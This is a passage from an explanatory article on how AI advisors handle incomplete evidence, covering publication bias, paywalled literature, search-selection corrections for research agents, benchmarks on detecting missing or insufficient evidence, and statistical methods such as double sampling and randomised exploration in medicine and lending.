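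Later training seems able to outweigh whatever models absorb from the literature. *OptimismBench* (2026) measures whether models' forecasts lean towards good or bad outcomes. On health questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini scored +19.9 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored −10.2, where positive scores mean optimism. Two Anthropic models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, also leaned in opposite directions. *OptimismBench* attributes these differences to how companies train their models after the initial training on text. Models presumably trained on much the same science can therefore have opposite biases, so a user can't assume that any particular advisor is too optimistic.

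Lee suggests comparing fields as a better test. If publication bias causes the errors, models should be most optimistic in the fields where the published success rate exceeds the true rate by the most. None of these studies has made this comparison. A funder could still check its own advisor on a small scale by taking registered trials that finished after the model's training data ended, showing the model each trial's record as it stood at registration, and comparing its predictions of success with the results.

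### What a search can open

Many advisors search for documents instead of relying on what they learned in training. Searching can bring in newer and more relevant evidence, but only from documents the software is allowed to open. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) lists its research agent's dependence on open-access (free-to-read) literature as a limitation.

AI agents can read more of the research in some fields than in others because publishing practices differ. Physicists and mathematicians usually post free drafts, and many funders of medical research require a free copy, but much of chemistry, engineering and the humanities stays behind paywalls. Suppose a drug and a competing medical device have 50 studies each, and an agent can open 40 of the drug studies but only 15 of the device studies. It may report that the device has much less evidence behind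 it, even though both have the same number of studies.

A paywall also biases the evidence if free and paywalled studies reach different results, and that bias could run in either direction. The bias from reading only abstracts is more predictable. An agent that can't open a paper often still reads its abstract, and Chauhan cites research showing that negative findings are less likely to appear in titles, abstracts and keywords. A search may therefore miss a paper with a null result, or return only its more positive parts.

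Missing documents especially affect questions about whether something exists. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) let groups of agents work on open problems in optimization and physical science, and ask what counts as new when the agents cannot access part of the literature. If an earlier proof is in a paywalled journal, an agent that finds nothing and answers "nobody has done this" commits over-closure.

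### Correcting for what the agent chose to read

An agent reads only a few of the documents it can open, and those few are not a random sample. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in deep-research agents, which are language models that run a series of searches and write a report with citations. An early document that supports a claim can lead the agent to search for similar ones and stop before it finds the opposing evidence. The report's conclusion can then be one-sided even if every citation is accurate.

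To measure the problem, the researchers fix a candidate pool, which is a list of all the documents available for a question. Each document gets a score from −1 (it opposes the claim) to +1 (it supports it), and the target is the average score in the pool. The agent's searches are then a sample from the pool, and the software logs the probability with which it picked each document. The correction is a close relative of the doubly robust estimator that the hospital could use for untested patients:

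$$\hat\theta = \bar m + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{Y_t - m_t}{N\,p_t\,s_t}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of documents in the pool, $K$ is the maximum number of rounds, and $T$ is the number that took place. $Y_t$ is the score of the document read in round $t$, $m_t$ is the score a model predicted for it before the search, and $\bar m$ is the average prediction for the whole pool. The agent had probability $p_t$ of picking that document and probability $s_t$ of continuing the search to round $t$.

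Suppose a pool has five supporting and five opposing documents, so the target is 0. The search engine favours supporting documents, so each has a 16% chance of being read next, compared with 4% for each opposing one. In five rounds, the agent typically reads four supporting documents and one opposing one, with an average score of 0.6. If the predictions are all 0, each supporting document counts as 1/(10 × 0.16) = 0.625 and each opposing one as −1/(10 × 0.04) = −2.5. The corrected average is (4 × 0.625 − 2.5)/5 = 0, which matches the target.

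But a single search can easily go differently. If the agent happens to read three supporting documents and two opposing ones, the corrected average is −0.625, which is further from the truth than the plain average of 0.2. The researchers therefore shrink the corrected figure, moving it roughly halfway back towards the prediction $\bar m$.

The method was tested on 200 questions from medical systematic reviews, with two fairly small language models choosing the searches, and on a public agent, Open Deep Research, with 36 debatable claims. The table gives the average distance from the target, so lower is better. The figures for the public agent are for its first two documents.

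| Estimate | Review questions | Public agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the documents read | 0.174 | 0.573 |
| Prediction for the whole pool, ignoring the search | 0.257 | 0.240 |
| Correction without shrinkage | 0.189 | 0.305 |
| Correction with shrinkage | 0.158 | 0.229 |

The full method reduced the error by 9.2% on the review questions and by 60.1% for the public agent. Nearly all of the 60.1% came from the predictions. Using them alone and ignoring everything the agent read would have cut the error by 58%. On the review questions, the correction increased the error until the researchers added shrinkage. In a further test with up to ten rounds, the full method had an error of 0.310. A much simpler method, which moved the average of the documents read most of the way towards a typical value from other questions, had an error of 0.243.

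The method made conclusions depend less on the order of the search results. When the researchers put supporting documents first in one run and opposing ones first in another, the public agent's plain averages differed by 0.585 and the corrected ones by 0.075. Xiao and colleagues prove that this small difference doesn't show how much the order mattered, because a correction that works brings both runs to the same target, however one-sided each run's reading was. Measuring how the order affects an agent requires running it both ways and comparing what it read. By the fourth search, the agent's queries differed between the two runs in 64% of pairs.

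Few users could apply the correction today. The researchers replaced the public agent's web search with a fixed set of documents and a tool that recorded the probability that each document would appear. An ordinary search engine doesn't report that probability, and if it always returns the same few results, the probability is zero for most other documents.

### Documents that the search cannot reach

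No weight can correct for a document with zero chance of selection. For this case, the researchers use the same reasoning as Manski's worst-case bounds. If a share $\rho$ of the pool is unreachable and the reachable documents have an average score of $\theta_+$, the average for the whole pool lies between

$$(1-\rho)\,\theta_+ - \rho \quad\text{and}\quad (1-\rho)\,\theta_+ + \rho.$$

Suppose each document is scored from −1 (against the claim) to +1 (for it), 30% of the documents are behind a paywall, and the rest have an average score of +0.4. The reachable documents contribute 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 to the overall average, and the paywalled ones can add or subtract up to 0.3. The overall average is therefore between −0.02 and 0.58, so an advisor that reports moderate support for the claim could be wrong about whether the full set of documents supports it or opposes it.

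The overall average would change sign only if the unreachable documents averaged below −0.93, meaning nearly all of them strongly opposed the claim. This is hard to believe if the only obstacle is a paywall, but easier to believe if the obstacle depends on the results. In the drug example, 560 of the 580 unpublished trials failed, so scoring each failure as −1 and each success as +1 gives an average of −0.93. Missing documents with that average would bring the overall average almost exactly to zero.

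The interval also quickly becomes too wide to be useful as access shrinks. In one simulation by Xiao and colleagues, the search chose documents by a fixed rule, and only 3.6% of the pool was reachable on average. The resulting interval was about 1.93 wide on a scale 2 wide.

All of these calculations apply only to the candidate pool, so they don't correct for documents outside it. If the pool is the 420 published drug trials, a perfect correction for the agent's searches gives an average score of −0.14, equivalent to a 43% success rate, but the average for all 1,000 trials is −0.60. Correcting for the unpublished trials requires a register of trials or a credible estimate of the publication rates, and the agent's search logs contain neither.

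## Whether a language model can tell that its evidence is incomplete

A language model that reads a partial record can still give safe advice if it recognises that the record is partial. Suppose a doctor asks an advisor about a chest-pain patient's earlier heart tests. Depending on what is missing, the advisor may need any of four abilities:

- **Noticing a deletion.** A letter from the patient's family doctor mentions a test, but the hospital's summary of the letter leaves it out.
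- **Judging whether the evidence is sufficient.** The file shows that the patient had a test but doesn't give the result.
- **Judging whether a record can support a "no".** The file lists no tests, but it may cover only visits to this hospital.
- **Inferring what an omission means.** No doctor has ever ordered a test, perhaps because the patient always looked well.

Researchers have tested these abilities separately, mostly on small or older models.

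### Noticing a deletion

Detecting missing evidence is easiest when the model can see both the full document and the shortened one. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy that lacked about a tenth of its lines, and asked them to list the missing lines. The benchmark has 4,302 such tasks, built from poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to software. The F1 score rewards listing the missing lines and penalises listing lines that are still there.

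A short computer program could score 100%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with 71.2%, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 42.0%, and no model scored above 40.0% on the software changes. In further tests on poems and number sequences, models tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, so a single omission may be especially hard for them to detect.

Models were much better at spotting added lines than missing ones. When the researchers inserted lines from *Harry Potter* instead of deleting lines, the three models they tried scored nearly 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the software. This may be partly because such a line looks odd in code, while a poem can still read well with a line missing.

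Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model looks up relevant pieces of its text. A missing line leaves nothing to look up. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" at every gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and that of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick from 40.2% to 62.1%. These gains fit the explanation, but the markers also show where the gaps are and how many lines to find, which would help even if attention were not the cause. Markers can also be added only by someone who already knows where the gaps are.

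These models date from early 2025 or before, and an agent that can run code could now compare the two versions with a program. That wouldn't work if the fuller version were a conversation and the shorter one a summary in different words. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studies this case using notes that software drafts from recordings of medical consultations. Companies often have a second language model, called a judge, check each note against the transcript.

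The study used 500 pairs of notes, each with one intact note and one containing a single error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202. The researchers couldn't use clinicians' own notes as the answer key because all 98 that they audited differed materially from the transcripts.

Across eight designs, the judges rated the flawed note below the intact one in 79% to 94% of pairs when content had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when content had been omitted. Ties counted as half, so guessing would score 50%. In practice, a judge is given only one note. The best design flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of intact notes, so a warning was very weak evidence that anything was missing.

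Rewording the prompt or asking eight times didn't fix this. It helped to make the judge first list the facts in the transcript, then check the note for each one. A single prompt with these instructions flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of perfect ones. The instructions replace the open question "is anything missing?" with many questions about particular facts. This method still misses most omissions, and it needs the transcript, which serves as the fuller list from an earlier step. An advisor that has only the note must guess what else a doctor might have said.

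Current models may be able to do better than this result, because the eight designs didn't let the judge reason before answering. With a judge from Google's Gemini family, one of the same designs flagged about 20% of notes with an omission and under 4% of perfect ones. Fox and colleagues run a judge commercially, so they have a financial interest in the subject. They cite an earlier study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors, but caught omissions about as often as other mistakes.

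### Judging whether the evidence is sufficient

A document can be about the right topic and still not answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a set of documents sufficient if it supports a plausible answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient to tell which country he lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. If the documents add that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, they become sufficient. A system can apply this definition while answering a question, because it doesn't require knowing the right answer.

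Given one worked example, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro judged whether documents contained enough information to answer a question, and agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. But when the documents were insufficient, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 often answered wrongly instead of abstaining. A model may thus detect missing evidence when asked to check for it but still fail to account for it when answering the original question.

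Refusing to answer in every such case would also lose some correct answers, because the leading models were right 35% to 62% of the time with insufficient documents. They could sometimes fill the gap from what they had learned in training. That is useful for a question about geography, but a model can't get one patient's heart test result from its training.

In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) told 12 openly available models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient documents, and refused up to 29.7% of the questions with sufficient documents.

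The researchers then built a separate detector called RINSE, which runs before the main model writes. It checks whether the documents cover each part of the question, whether any passage contains a possible answer, and whether a small language model, given the passages together, classifies them as sufficient. In tests on pairs of evidence sets, one sufficient and one insufficient, RINSE gave the sufficient set the higher score in 83.7% of pairs. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model released in September 2026, scored 78.4% when asked directly whether the evidence was sufficient.

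Most of the points that GPT-6 Luna lost in this comparison came from ties. Luna answered only yes or no, and it gave both sides the same answer in 26% to 57% of pairs, depending on the data set. Each tie counts as half, so ties account for at least 13 of the 21.6 points lost, and Luna preferred the worse evidence in at most about 9% of pairs.

RINSE was also less impressive as a filter in front of the 12 models, which is how a user would use it. It lowered the share of cases with insufficient evidence that the models answered from 63.6% to 51.1%, but it also lowered the share of cases with sufficient evidence that they answered, from 86.1% to 78.3%.

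A simple instruction worked much better in a small pilot. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) wrote 30 cases in which a user asks a three-part question and the reference material usually covers only one or two parts. For example, a student might ask whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English score a course requires and whether an average of 70% is enough, but the material doesn't mention averages. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts. When Mohammadi added one sentence telling the model to use only the material and point out any parts it didn't cover, the model made none. The figure for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B fell from 90% to 6%.

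Those figures depend on the verdicts of a model, Haiku 4.5 itself. When Mohammadi used the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge instead, the drop for Haiku was from 85% to 2%. Sonnet also found that, even with the added sentence, Haiku attached an unsupported claim to 17% of the parts that the material did cover. Typically, Haiku made the material sound firmer than it was, as when "most programmes require 6.5" became a flat requirement of 6.5. This is a small kind of over-closure, because the answer leaves out the possibility that some programmes don't require 6.5.

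An instruction worked in Mohammadi's pilot, but the 12 models tested by Chen and colleagues ignored a similar one. The studies used different models and had different gaps in the evidence, and either could explain the results. Mohammadi's material didn't address the uncovered parts at all, while Chen and colleagues used passages that name the right people and places and lack only the needed fact. Mohammadi cites 2026 work by Yohanes Setiawan that found the same pattern, in which an instruction to abstain worked when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. The instruction is therefore worth adding, since it takes almost no effort, but it isn't reliable when the evidence is close to the topic.

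Sufficiency also doesn't depend on how the documents were selected. The 420 published drug trials in the earlier example support a plausible success rate of 43%, although the true rate is 20%. An advisor could pass every test of sufficiency and still give the funder the 43% figure.

### Judging whether a record can support a "no"

Many questions to an advisor are about whether something exists, such as an allergy, a previous conviction or an earlier study. If the record doesn't mention it, the right answer depends on what the record covers. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, built a benchmark called CROWN-QA for this problem. Write $S(q)$ for everything the question asks about and $S(E)$ for everything the evidence covers. When the evidence contains no sign of the thing in question, "no" is correct only if the evidence is complete for $S(E)$ and

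$$S(q) \subseteq S(E).$$

Otherwise the answer is "unknown". Answering "no" in that case is over-closure, and answering "unknown" when the record does support a "no" is under-closure.

The main part of the benchmark has 2,500 matched pairs. The two versions in each pair have the same question and facts, and differ only in how they describe the source. In one pair, the question is whether a fictional conference published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title, and the facts are three other titles. The answer is "no" when the titles come from the conference's "master index" and "unknown" when they come from its "highlights digest". In half of the pairs, the source in the "unknown" version is a complete list of something narrower, such as one section of the conference.

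An advisor can avoid all over-closure by always answering "unknown", or all under-closure by always answering "no", but either way it gets no pairs right. The table gives both error rates for three models.

| Prompt | Claude Haiku 4.5: over / under | Qwen3.5 9B: over / under | Gemma 4 12B: over / under |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question and evidence only | 40.8% / 11.8% | 37.2% / 21.6% | 76.0% / 0.9% |
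| Adds the rule for when "no" is correct | 13.3% / 19.6% | 26.9% / 13.2% | 44.6% / 5.4% |
| Rule, with step-by-step reasoning | 12.4% / 7.8% | 27.9% / 4.4% | 24.8% / 4.9% |
| Rule, with "unknown" if in doubt | 12.1% / 21.7% | 13.0% / 30.6% | 31.0% / 6.8% |
| Rule, then a second look at the answer | 16.6% / 13.1% | 8.8% / 42.3% | 51.8% / 2.0% |

Stating the rule helped every model overall. Otherwise, the prompts often reduced one kind of error but increased the other. Asking for a second look cut Qwen's unfounded "no" answers (over-closure) by two-thirds but more than tripled its unwarranted "unknown" answers (under-closure), while the same prompt made Gemma answer "no" more often. If a developer reports only that a new prompt reduced unfounded "no" answers, the prompt may simply have made the advisor say "unknown" more often.

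Haiku's 12.4% may sound tolerable, but its effect depends on how many records are partial. Suppose an advisor gets 1,000 questions about things that its records don't mention, and 800 of them rest on partial records. It answers "no" to 12.4% of the 800, or about 99, without grounds. It also answers "no" to 92.2% of the other 200, or about 184, with good grounds. About 35% of its "no" answers are therefore unfounded. In general the share is

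$$\frac{\pi o}{\pi o + (1-\pi)(1-u)},$$

where $\pi$ is the proportion of partial records, $o$ the over-closure rate and $u$ the under-closure rate. If half the records were partial, the share would be 12%. Some unfounded answers will happen to be true, since most patients whose files mention no latex allergy don't have one. But the doctor who gets the answer can't tell it from one that rests on a complete record.

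Even 35% is too optimistic for many real records, because the rates behind it average over easy and hard cases. When the evidence included a plain statement of whether it was complete, Haiku with the rule and reasoning got every complete-versus-partial pair right. When the only clue was the source's name, such as "highlights digest", it was right about 92.9% of the complete versions and 22.1% of the partial ones. At those rates, 77% of the advisor's "no" answers would be unfounded.

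The models usually answered "no" to both versions, which ambiguity in the wording would not excuse. Saying that a master index "lists these paper titles" doesn't quite rule out that it lists others, so one might object to the labels, but this would only justify answering "unknown" to both.

The weakness also appeared with real documents. Min and colleagues took lists of papers from two research conferences and asked whether any title contained a certain phrase. With the same prompt, Haiku was right every time when it saw both full lists, 98.1% of the time when it saw only one full list, and 27.8% of the time when it saw some of the titles from each. On drug labels it made no mistakes with either a full section or a single subsection, probably because numbered headings show where each one starts and ends.

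The researchers also had the models write down what the question asked about, what the evidence covered, and whether the second included the first. When a model's conclusion was wrong, its first mistake was most often in describing what the evidence covered. That was the first mistake in 45% of Haiku's wrong conclusions and 72% of Gemma's.

A hospital can do that step for the model by storing a plain statement of coverage with every list, such as "tests at this hospital since 2019; tests elsewhere not included". When the evidence stated its coverage outright, all three models, with the rule and reasoning, got at least 94.9% of complete-versus-partial pairs right. The statement should sit next to the list it describes. When the text mentioned a complete source but the displayed facts didn't amount to one, Haiku's share of correct pairs fell to 75.6% and Qwen's to 33.3%. Somebody still has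 to find out what each list covers by tracing the recording process.

### Inferring what an omission means

The fact that a value is missing can also be evidence. Conventional prediction models can learn this from missing-value indicators, but a language model that reads one patient's file must have learned it in training or get it from the prompt. Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2026), in *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness*, tested this by having language models read the first 48 hours of measurements from 500 patients in a coronary care unit and estimate each patient's chance of dying in the unit.

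In these data, knowing which values were missing helped predict the outcome. When the researchers added missing-value indicators to a simple statistical model, its log-loss fell from 0.579 to 0.518. Log-loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so lower is better. Always predicting 50% would give 0.693.

The table shows the log-loss for four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-3 model, from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters.

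| Prompt | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lists only the tests with a result | 1.069 | 0.618 | 0.533 | 0.595 |
| Marks the other tests "Not measured" | 1.047 | 0.633 | 0.534 | 0.572 |
| Also asks the model to work out what the gaps mean | 0.878 | 0.609 | 0.568 | 0.644 |
| Also says that gaps mean the doctor thought the patient stable | 0.836 | 0.507 | 0.426 | 0.489 |

The "Not measured" labels alone made almost no difference on average. Asking the models to work out what the labels meant helped the smallest model but made the two largest worse, because they tended to raise their risk estimates. Telling the models what the labels meant helped all four.

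This looks like evidence that a language model can use missing measurements once someone explains what they mean, but the instruction also told the models to treat absent measurements "as a protective signal". If the models had been overestimating risk, as the figures above 0.693 suggest for the smallest one, any instruction to lower their estimates could have improved the score. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the instruction tended to help the same patients as the indicators did in the statistical model. That is some evidence that the language models used the missing measurements, though a survivor's prediction improves in either kind of model whenever the estimated risk goes down. A better experiment would include an instruction that lowers the estimated risk by a similar amount without mentioning the missing measurements.

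Examples did not make up for the lack of an explanation. With "Not measured" labels and 20 other patients' records and outcomes in the prompt, the 14B model's log-loss rose from 0.534 to 0.640. Because the examples included severely ill patients who died, the models became overconfident that similar patients would die. But the 4B model did best of all with both 50 examples and the explanation (log-loss 0.391).

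The explanation also has to be true of the hospital that uses it. In the Boston records that Agniel and colleagues studied, patients without a cholesterol test were more likely to die than those with one. An advisor told that every missing test is reassuring would wrongly judge the untested patients to be at lower risk. It would also be wrong to find a missing test reassuring on a day when the laboratory's machine was broken.

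### What a model could know about unseen evidence

A model could pass all of these tests without being able to judge how unseen evidence differs from seen evidence. AbsenceBench and the clinical notes come with a fuller source to compare against. The sufficiency tests and CROWN-QA reward a model for recognising that evidence is missing, regardless of what that evidence would have shown. In the coronary-care study, which comes closest to testing this judgement, the models did well only after the researchers had supplied the answer.

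*Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter, 2024) argues that language models are generally prone to metacognitive myopia, a psychological term for using information well but paying little attention to how it reached you. Suppose three sources discuss military spending. All three give the same four arguments for raising it and the same two for cutting it, and four further arguments for cutting it appear in only one source each. There are more distinct arguments for cutting (six against four), but a reader who counts mentions finds more for raising (twelve against ten). Scholten and colleagues expect language models to behave like that reader.

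Their argument is theoretical and predates today's models. Igoe and colleagues' finding that models react too strongly to each new result is consistent with this argument, but their experiment didn't vary how the results had been selected. A direct test could give a model a summary of 180 successful drug trials and 240 failed ones, and ask it to estimate the success rate of all such trials. One version would describe the 420 as every trial in a register, and the other as the published trials in a field where failures are a third as likely to be published as successes. The right answers are 43% and 20%. A strong model would probably manage that arithmetic, so it would be more informative to say only that the trials were published, and see whether the model lowers its estimate without being told that failures are published less often.

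A large model could probably often infer how missing evidence differs from the evidence it has, because its training text includes medical guidelines on when to order a test, studies of publication bias, and lawyers' complaints about missing judgments. From such sources it could infer that untested chest-pain patients are probably healthier than tested ones, or that unpublished trials mostly failed. One way to check is to have a model predict, for each of the 233 laboratory tests whose use predicted survival in the Boston study, whether patients who had the test were more or less likely to die. Always answering "more likely" would be right for 211 of them, so the other 22 should be scored separately. The study is public and may be in the model's training data, so a hospital should repeat the exercise with its own records.

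General knowledge of medicine can't settle how large the difference is in one emergency department. One completion of the chest-pain record has 180 sick patients among the 600 untested, and the other has 30. Which is right depends on how that department's doctors work, and perhaps nobody has written that down. The hospital could use a model's estimate as one more expert opinion when it chooses a range for Γ. It shouldn't count ten models as ten experts, because they were trained on much the same literature and will have the same gaps.

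### A paired test for any advisor

Most of the models in these studies, though not GPT-6 Luna, are small or old, so their error rates are a poor guide to a current advisor's. CROWN-QA's method works with any advisor that reads text, and a hospital, bank or law firm can use it to measure its own advisor's error rates on its own records in a few days.

A test of whether a language model can tell that its evidence is incomplete could start with about 100 real questions about something that a record doesn't mention, such as whether the patient reported a latex allergy on admission. Each question would have at least two versions of the evidence that contain the same facts and differ only in what the source covers.

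| Evidence | Right answer |
| --- | --- |
| Admission questionnaire, all sections completed (drugs, foods, latex). Allergies reported: penicillin. | No |
| Admission questionnaire, drug section completed. Allergies reported: penicillin. | Unknown |
| Allergies mentioned in the referral letter: penicillin. | Unknown |

A test of the advisor should use the headings and phrases that appear in the organisation's own files, because the models in CROWN-QA did worst when the source only implied that it was incomplete. The versions should be alike in length and layout, because Chen and colleagues found that in one data set, counting the passages picked out the sufficient evidence 89% of the time. The test should also include some questions where the record does mention the allergy, to check that the advisor can find what is there.

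The tester should then run every version in a new conversation, with the advisor's normal prompt and settings, and repeat the whole test on another day. For one of Mohammadi's cases, nine out of ten runs agreed on the first day, but three more runs the following week all contradicted them. Whoever scores the answers shouldn't know which version the advisor saw. A hedged claim still counts as a claim, so "I can't be sure, but the patient has no latex allergy" should be scored as a "no".

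Report over-closure, under-closure and the share of pairs with both answers right.

| Advisor | Over-closure | Under-closure | Both right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always answers "no" | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Always answers "unknown" | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 on CROWN-QA, with the rule and reasoning | 12.4% | 7.8% | 79.8% |

The next step is to estimate what share of the organisation's records are partial and put all three numbers into the formula for unfounded "no" answers. Even after a perfect score on 100 pairs, the true over-closure rate could be about 3%. If 80% of records are partial, that rate would make 11% of the "no" answers unfounded. An advisor that screens for dangerous allergies needs a longer test than one that looks up old newspaper articles.

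A second set of pairs can test whether the advisor takes into account why a result is missing. Both versions of a case describe the same patient with a blank blood test, but in one the doctor saw no need for the test, and in the other the laboratory's machine was out of order. In the earlier example, 5% of patients whose doctors chose not to test them had heart disease, compared with 15% of all patients, so the estimated risk should be clearly higher when the machine was broken. An advisor that gives the same figure for both is ignoring the reason. Other pairs can check for the opposite error, which is changing the estimate when the reason is irrelevant. In these pairs, neither reason has anything to do with the patient, such as a broken machine and a dropped sample, so the estimate should stay the same.

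## Obtaining evidence that was never recorded

A hospital that can't settle its decision from the records can collect new evidence. It can test some of the 600 chest-pain patients whom doctors sent home without a test. It can also ask doctors what they noticed about patients but didn't write down.

### Testing a sample of the untested

Suppose the hospital picks 60 of the 600 by lottery, invites them back, and finds heart disease in 6. The best estimate is that 10% of the 600, or 60 patients, have the disease. Adding the 120 known cases gives 180, or 18% of all 1,000 patients.

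This method is called double sampling. Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz of the US Census Bureau described it in 1946 for postal surveys, in which interviewers would visit a random sample of the people who hadn't returned the form. The margin of error for the overall rate is

$$1.96 \times \frac{N_0}{N}\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{m}\left(1-\frac{m}{N_0}\right)},$$

where $N$ is the number of patients, $N_0$ the number untested at first, $m$ the number in the follow-up sample, and $p_0$ the disease rate found in that sample.

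| Evidence about the 600 | Overall rate | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None, and no assumptions | – | 12% to 72% |
| None, but assumed to be like the 400 tested patients | 30% | Depends on the assumption |
| 60 tested at random, 6 positive | 18% | 13.7% to 22.3% |
| 300 tested at random, 30 positive | 18% | 16.6% to 19.4% |

Sixty tests are enough to reject the 30% figure, but the range still includes the hospital's 20% threshold. The range from 300 tests excludes the threshold, and about 210 tests would have been enough to do so. Random selection matters more here than the number of tests. In the earlier example of pooled hospitals, 40,000 tests that doctors had chosen gave an answer that was wrong by 15 percentage points.

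The follow-up also tests whether results were missing at random given the ECG, which was impossible with the original records. If they were, about 105 of the 600 would be sick, give or take 30. The estimate from the 300 follow-up tests is 60, give or take 14, and the difference is too large to be chance.

These ranges describe the 1,000 patients who have already come in, but the hospital is deciding about future patients. Even if future patients come from the same population, their disease rate will differ by chance from the rate in the first 1,000. Allowing for this widens the last range to 15.2% to 20.8%, which includes the threshold again. Testing all 600 would hardly narrow this range, so the hospital would do better to follow up a sample from more visits. With 4,000 patients and 600 random follow-up tests, the same disease rates would give a range of 16.3% to 19.7%.

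Some patients won't come back, and they may differ from those who do. If the hospital invites 300 patients, 240 attend and 24 test positive, anywhere from none to all of the other 60 could be sick. The overall rate is then between 16.8% and 28.8%, before any sampling error. It would reach 20% if 16 of the 60 (about 27%) were sick, and 27% is nearly the rate among patients whom doctors chose to test. A hospital should therefore spend part of its budget on persuading people to attend, even if that means inviting fewer of them.

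The example also assumes a perfect and harmless test. Cardiac catheterisation is invasive and would be hard to justify in people whom doctors consider healthy. A safer test would be easier to justify, but its errors would add to the uncertainty.

### Randomised exploration

A lender can't find out whether someone it refused last year would have repaid, because it only sees repayment on loans it has granted. Randomised exploration means making a small share of decisions at random, in order to observe some outcomes that the usual rule would not have produced.

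Suppose a lender would normally refuse 10,000 applicants, 4,000 close to its cutoff and 6,000 well below it. It instead lends to a random 5% of the first group and a random 1% of the second.

| | Close to the cutoff | Well below it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Loans granted at random | 200 | 60 |
| Defaults | 50 | 30 |
| Applicants each loan stands for | 20 | 100 |
| Estimated defaults if all had loans | 1,000 | 3,000 |

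The estimated default rate is 40%, while simply counting defaults among the 260 loans would give 31%. The weights are reliable because the lender set the probabilities itself, whereas a hospital can only estimate how likely its doctors were to test each patient. The estimate still has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, nearly all of it from the 60 loans in the second group.

Monedo, the online lender whose data Kozodoi and colleagues used, issued 1,967 small loans in Spain to randomly selected applicants. About 530 more of these loans went bad than would have among the same number of ordinary approvals. If each bad loan lost €300, a figure made up for illustration, the experiment would have cost about €160,000. A company that makes 100,000 loans a year would recover this in a year if better decisions saved it €1.60 per loan. The random sample showed that some standard corrections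 for refused applicants made a scorecard worse.

A default harms the borrower as well as the lender, because the borrower may end up with debts and a damaged credit record. If a court released defendants by lottery, some could commit crimes against other people. That is one reason to use existing differences between judges instead, as the New York bail study did.

Exploration is easiest to defend when the decision-maker is nearly indifferent between the two options, since then neither choice is clearly worse for the person. A lender can start with applicants just below its cutoff, cap the size of the loans and tell applicants about the scheme. But if nobody well below the cutoff ever gets a loan, the lender can only extrapolate about whether those applicants would repay. Ethical limits on exploration therefore also limit the evidence available to the advisor, and its developer should say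 which kinds of case they exclude.

### How an advisor shapes its own data

Once people follow an advisor, its advice affects which outcomes the next version can learn from. If the advisor recommends against testing patients with normal ECGs, the hospital will soon have too few recent test results for such patients to tell whether the recommendation was wrong.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, study performative prediction when the developer sees only some outcomes. A prediction model is performative when it changes the population it makes predictions about, as when applicants change their behaviour to get a better credit score. Earlier work showed that repeated retraining can produce a stable model under certain conditions, but it assumed that the developer sees every outcome.

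Their main example shows that selective labels can cause failure even if the population never changes. Everyone in it would repay a loan. Of the applicants, 90% are of one type (A here) and 10% are of another (B). The model can learn only how strongly to favour B over A. If it were trained on everyone's outcomes, it would learn no preference, and the lender would accept all applicants. But if the first version favours B even slightly, the lender accepts only B applicants. Because they all repay, and the lender never finds out that A applicants would have repaid too, retraining strengthens the preference to the maximum the model allows.

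This example is deliberately artificial because a realistic model could also learn that everyone repays. It shows that the failure is possible but not how common it is.

Accepting a few type A applicants at random would fix the problem, but only if the lender weights them correctly. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants and the lender also accepts a random 1% of type A. It then has outcomes for 100 B applicants and 9 A applicants. If the lender retrained the model on those 109 without weighting them, the model would give type A only an 8% chance of repaying. Counting each A applicant as 100 people removes the preference for B.

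For lenders that don't explore, Valdrighi and colleagues propose setting a lower and an upper limit on each refused applicant's chance of repayment, then training the model against the worst case within those limits. The limits come from similar applicants whom the lender accepted at some point. For example, suppose accepted applicants with a credit score of 60 repay 70% of the time, and the rate can change by at most 2 percentage points for each point of score. A refused applicant with a score of 50 then has a chance of repaying between 50% and 90%.

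The maximum rate of change is a sensitivity parameter that can't be estimated from data on applicants a lender chose to accept. The researchers instead estimated it from randomly accepted applicants in a simulated loan market where the true value was 0.15. Their method, which aims for a cautious upper limit, gave 0.457 with 200 random acceptances, 0.287 with 2,000 and 0.207 with 10,000. Using 0.287 barely affected the model's prediction error.

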